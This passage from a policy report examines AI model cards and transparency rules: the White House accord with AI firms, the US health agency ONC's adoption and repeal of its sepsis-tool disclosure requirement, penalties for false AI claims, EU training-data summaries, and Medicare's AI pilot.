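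Instead, the White House has negotiated promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

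The accord falls between self-regulation and law. The companies made specific promises to a government that buys AI, approves exports and could propose legislation, so breaking those promises might hurt them. But the commitments are voluntary, and nobody can take a company to court just for missing the deadline. Amazon and Microsoft, which have published dozens of cards between them, are not among the six companies.

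The deadlines are in an awkward order because the companies must hire auditors before they know the minimum standards. They will also choose and pay the auditors, which may make them lenient. METR's work at Anthropic showed that inside access can reveal weaknesses missing from public documents. Whether these audits reveal such weaknesses to customers will depend on what the auditors may see and publish.

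### Model cards in American hospitals

An American health agency has tried making model cards compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified products, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

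In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule. From the start of 2025, makers of certified software had to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool they supplied, such as a program that warns of sepsis. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the facts were meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

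The facts included who had funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, its known risks and how well it worked. The software had to present them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC had drawn on the voluntary "Model Facts" label, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) first wrote for its own sepsis model. DIHI then revised the label to match the rule (*‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*).

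On 29 December 2025, before the requirement was a year old, ONC proposed to drop it. The proposal, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register (2025). One reason was political. The new administration had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that ONC cited when it adopted HTI-1, and had told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. ONC also gave practical reasons:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, according to software makers.
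- The expected savings had not appeared. ONC had once estimated that better choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years.
- Makers of certified software had to comply, while other companies selling similar tools did not.
- Makers found the rule burdensome and thought it held back innovation.

ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the cards were inside hospitals' own software, where outsiders could not see who opened them. Software can easily count how often users open a page, so ONC could have settled the question by requiring makers to report that number. One year was also too short to measure much of a ten-year saving.

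But ONC was entitled to ask for evidence of benefit, and the rule's supporters had little. California's attorney general replied that many hospitals had told his office they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the tools worked. His inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so the hospitals' answers show why they might want cards but can't show whether the cards helped.

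The California Department of Justice also cited a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses from members rated transparency as important. People who join a coalition on responsible AI are likely to say that whether or not they read model cards. The department's other example is stronger because it concerns what hospitals did. The coalition had put its own model cards to use in 36 health systems. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online book, says the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card format in their AI oversight programmes.

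Both examples suggest that ONC was looking for the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed dropping the cards, and that some commenters made this point. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert won't stop to read about training data, but the committee that decides whether to buy the tool has weeks to decide and can later compare the tool's results with the vendor's promises.

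ONC finalised the repeal of the model card requirements anyway, although it removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lighter rules will bring more software makers into the market and give hospitals more choice.

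The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. This total is based on a saving of $108.1 million a year, reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), which the government assumes will continue forever. Discounting it at 7% a year gives 108.1 ÷ 0.07, or about $1,544 million. The total covers every change in the rule, so it isn't the cost of the model cards alone. Software makers would get most of the saving, while hospitals may have to spend more to find the same information.

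Hospitals will still need much of this information. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require disclosure of the 31 facts in their purchase contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but small rural hospitals, which the legal requirement helped most, have much less bargaining power.

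### Penalties for false statements

A provider can break the law by publishing a false figure even if no law required it to publish anything. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission used its general power over deceptive business practices against IntelliVision, a face recognition company. It alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the commission said it had used pictures of only about 100,000 people. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing.

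Texas reached a similar settlement that September with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would have required checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. The Texas attorney general said the claims were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing.

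Either kind of action could apply to a false number in a service card. The newer AI laws add narrower rules. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers for false statements as well as for missing reports. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that answers its request for documents with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but that rule doesn't cover every figure in a public card.

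Omissions are harder to punish, because a prosecutor usually has to show that they made the rest of the document misleading. For example, AWS's card for Rekognition doesn't name the group with the lowest success rate, but the rate it gives can still be true.

Vague wording is even safer for companies. AIAL found that Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which is true even if Microsoft doesn't use them. A ban on false statements can therefore make cards less informative unless another rule sets a minimum level of detail. The good-faith exception in SB 53 should help a little, since it gives some protection to developers whose honest estimates turn out to be wrong.

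### Better information or more documents

Legal requirements have led companies to publish more documents. AIAL noticed many additional training-data summaries as the August deadline arrived, and Amazon updated its summary for Nova 2 Lite six days beforehand. Some of these documents contain information new to the public, such as the differences between Anthropic's models. But a C for transparency after a year's notice is a poor result, and nobody has shown that a summary helped a copyright owner or customer make a better decision.

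The rules seem to work best when companies can't easily dispute their meaning. A regulator can easily check whether a report appeared by the day of release, but will find it much harder to judge whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed". The Commission could improve the European summaries quickly by rejecting any that leave out the edition of Common Crawl, the crawler's name or the list of websites. If it accepts the current summaries, providers will reasonably conclude that a grade of C is enough.

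Regulators can also collect evidence about how a system performs after customers start using it, which a document written at release can't contain. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after human review. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not approved (22 ÷ 38). This isn't an error rate, because some of those requests may have been doubtful cases that the system was meant to pass to a person. Patients and doctors can still learn more about the system from this figure than from a general promise of human oversight.

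Medicare did not announce the problems it found, which included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. They became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. People won't be able to get AI developers' incident reports that way in New York next year, because the RAISE Act exempts the reports from the state's public-records law.
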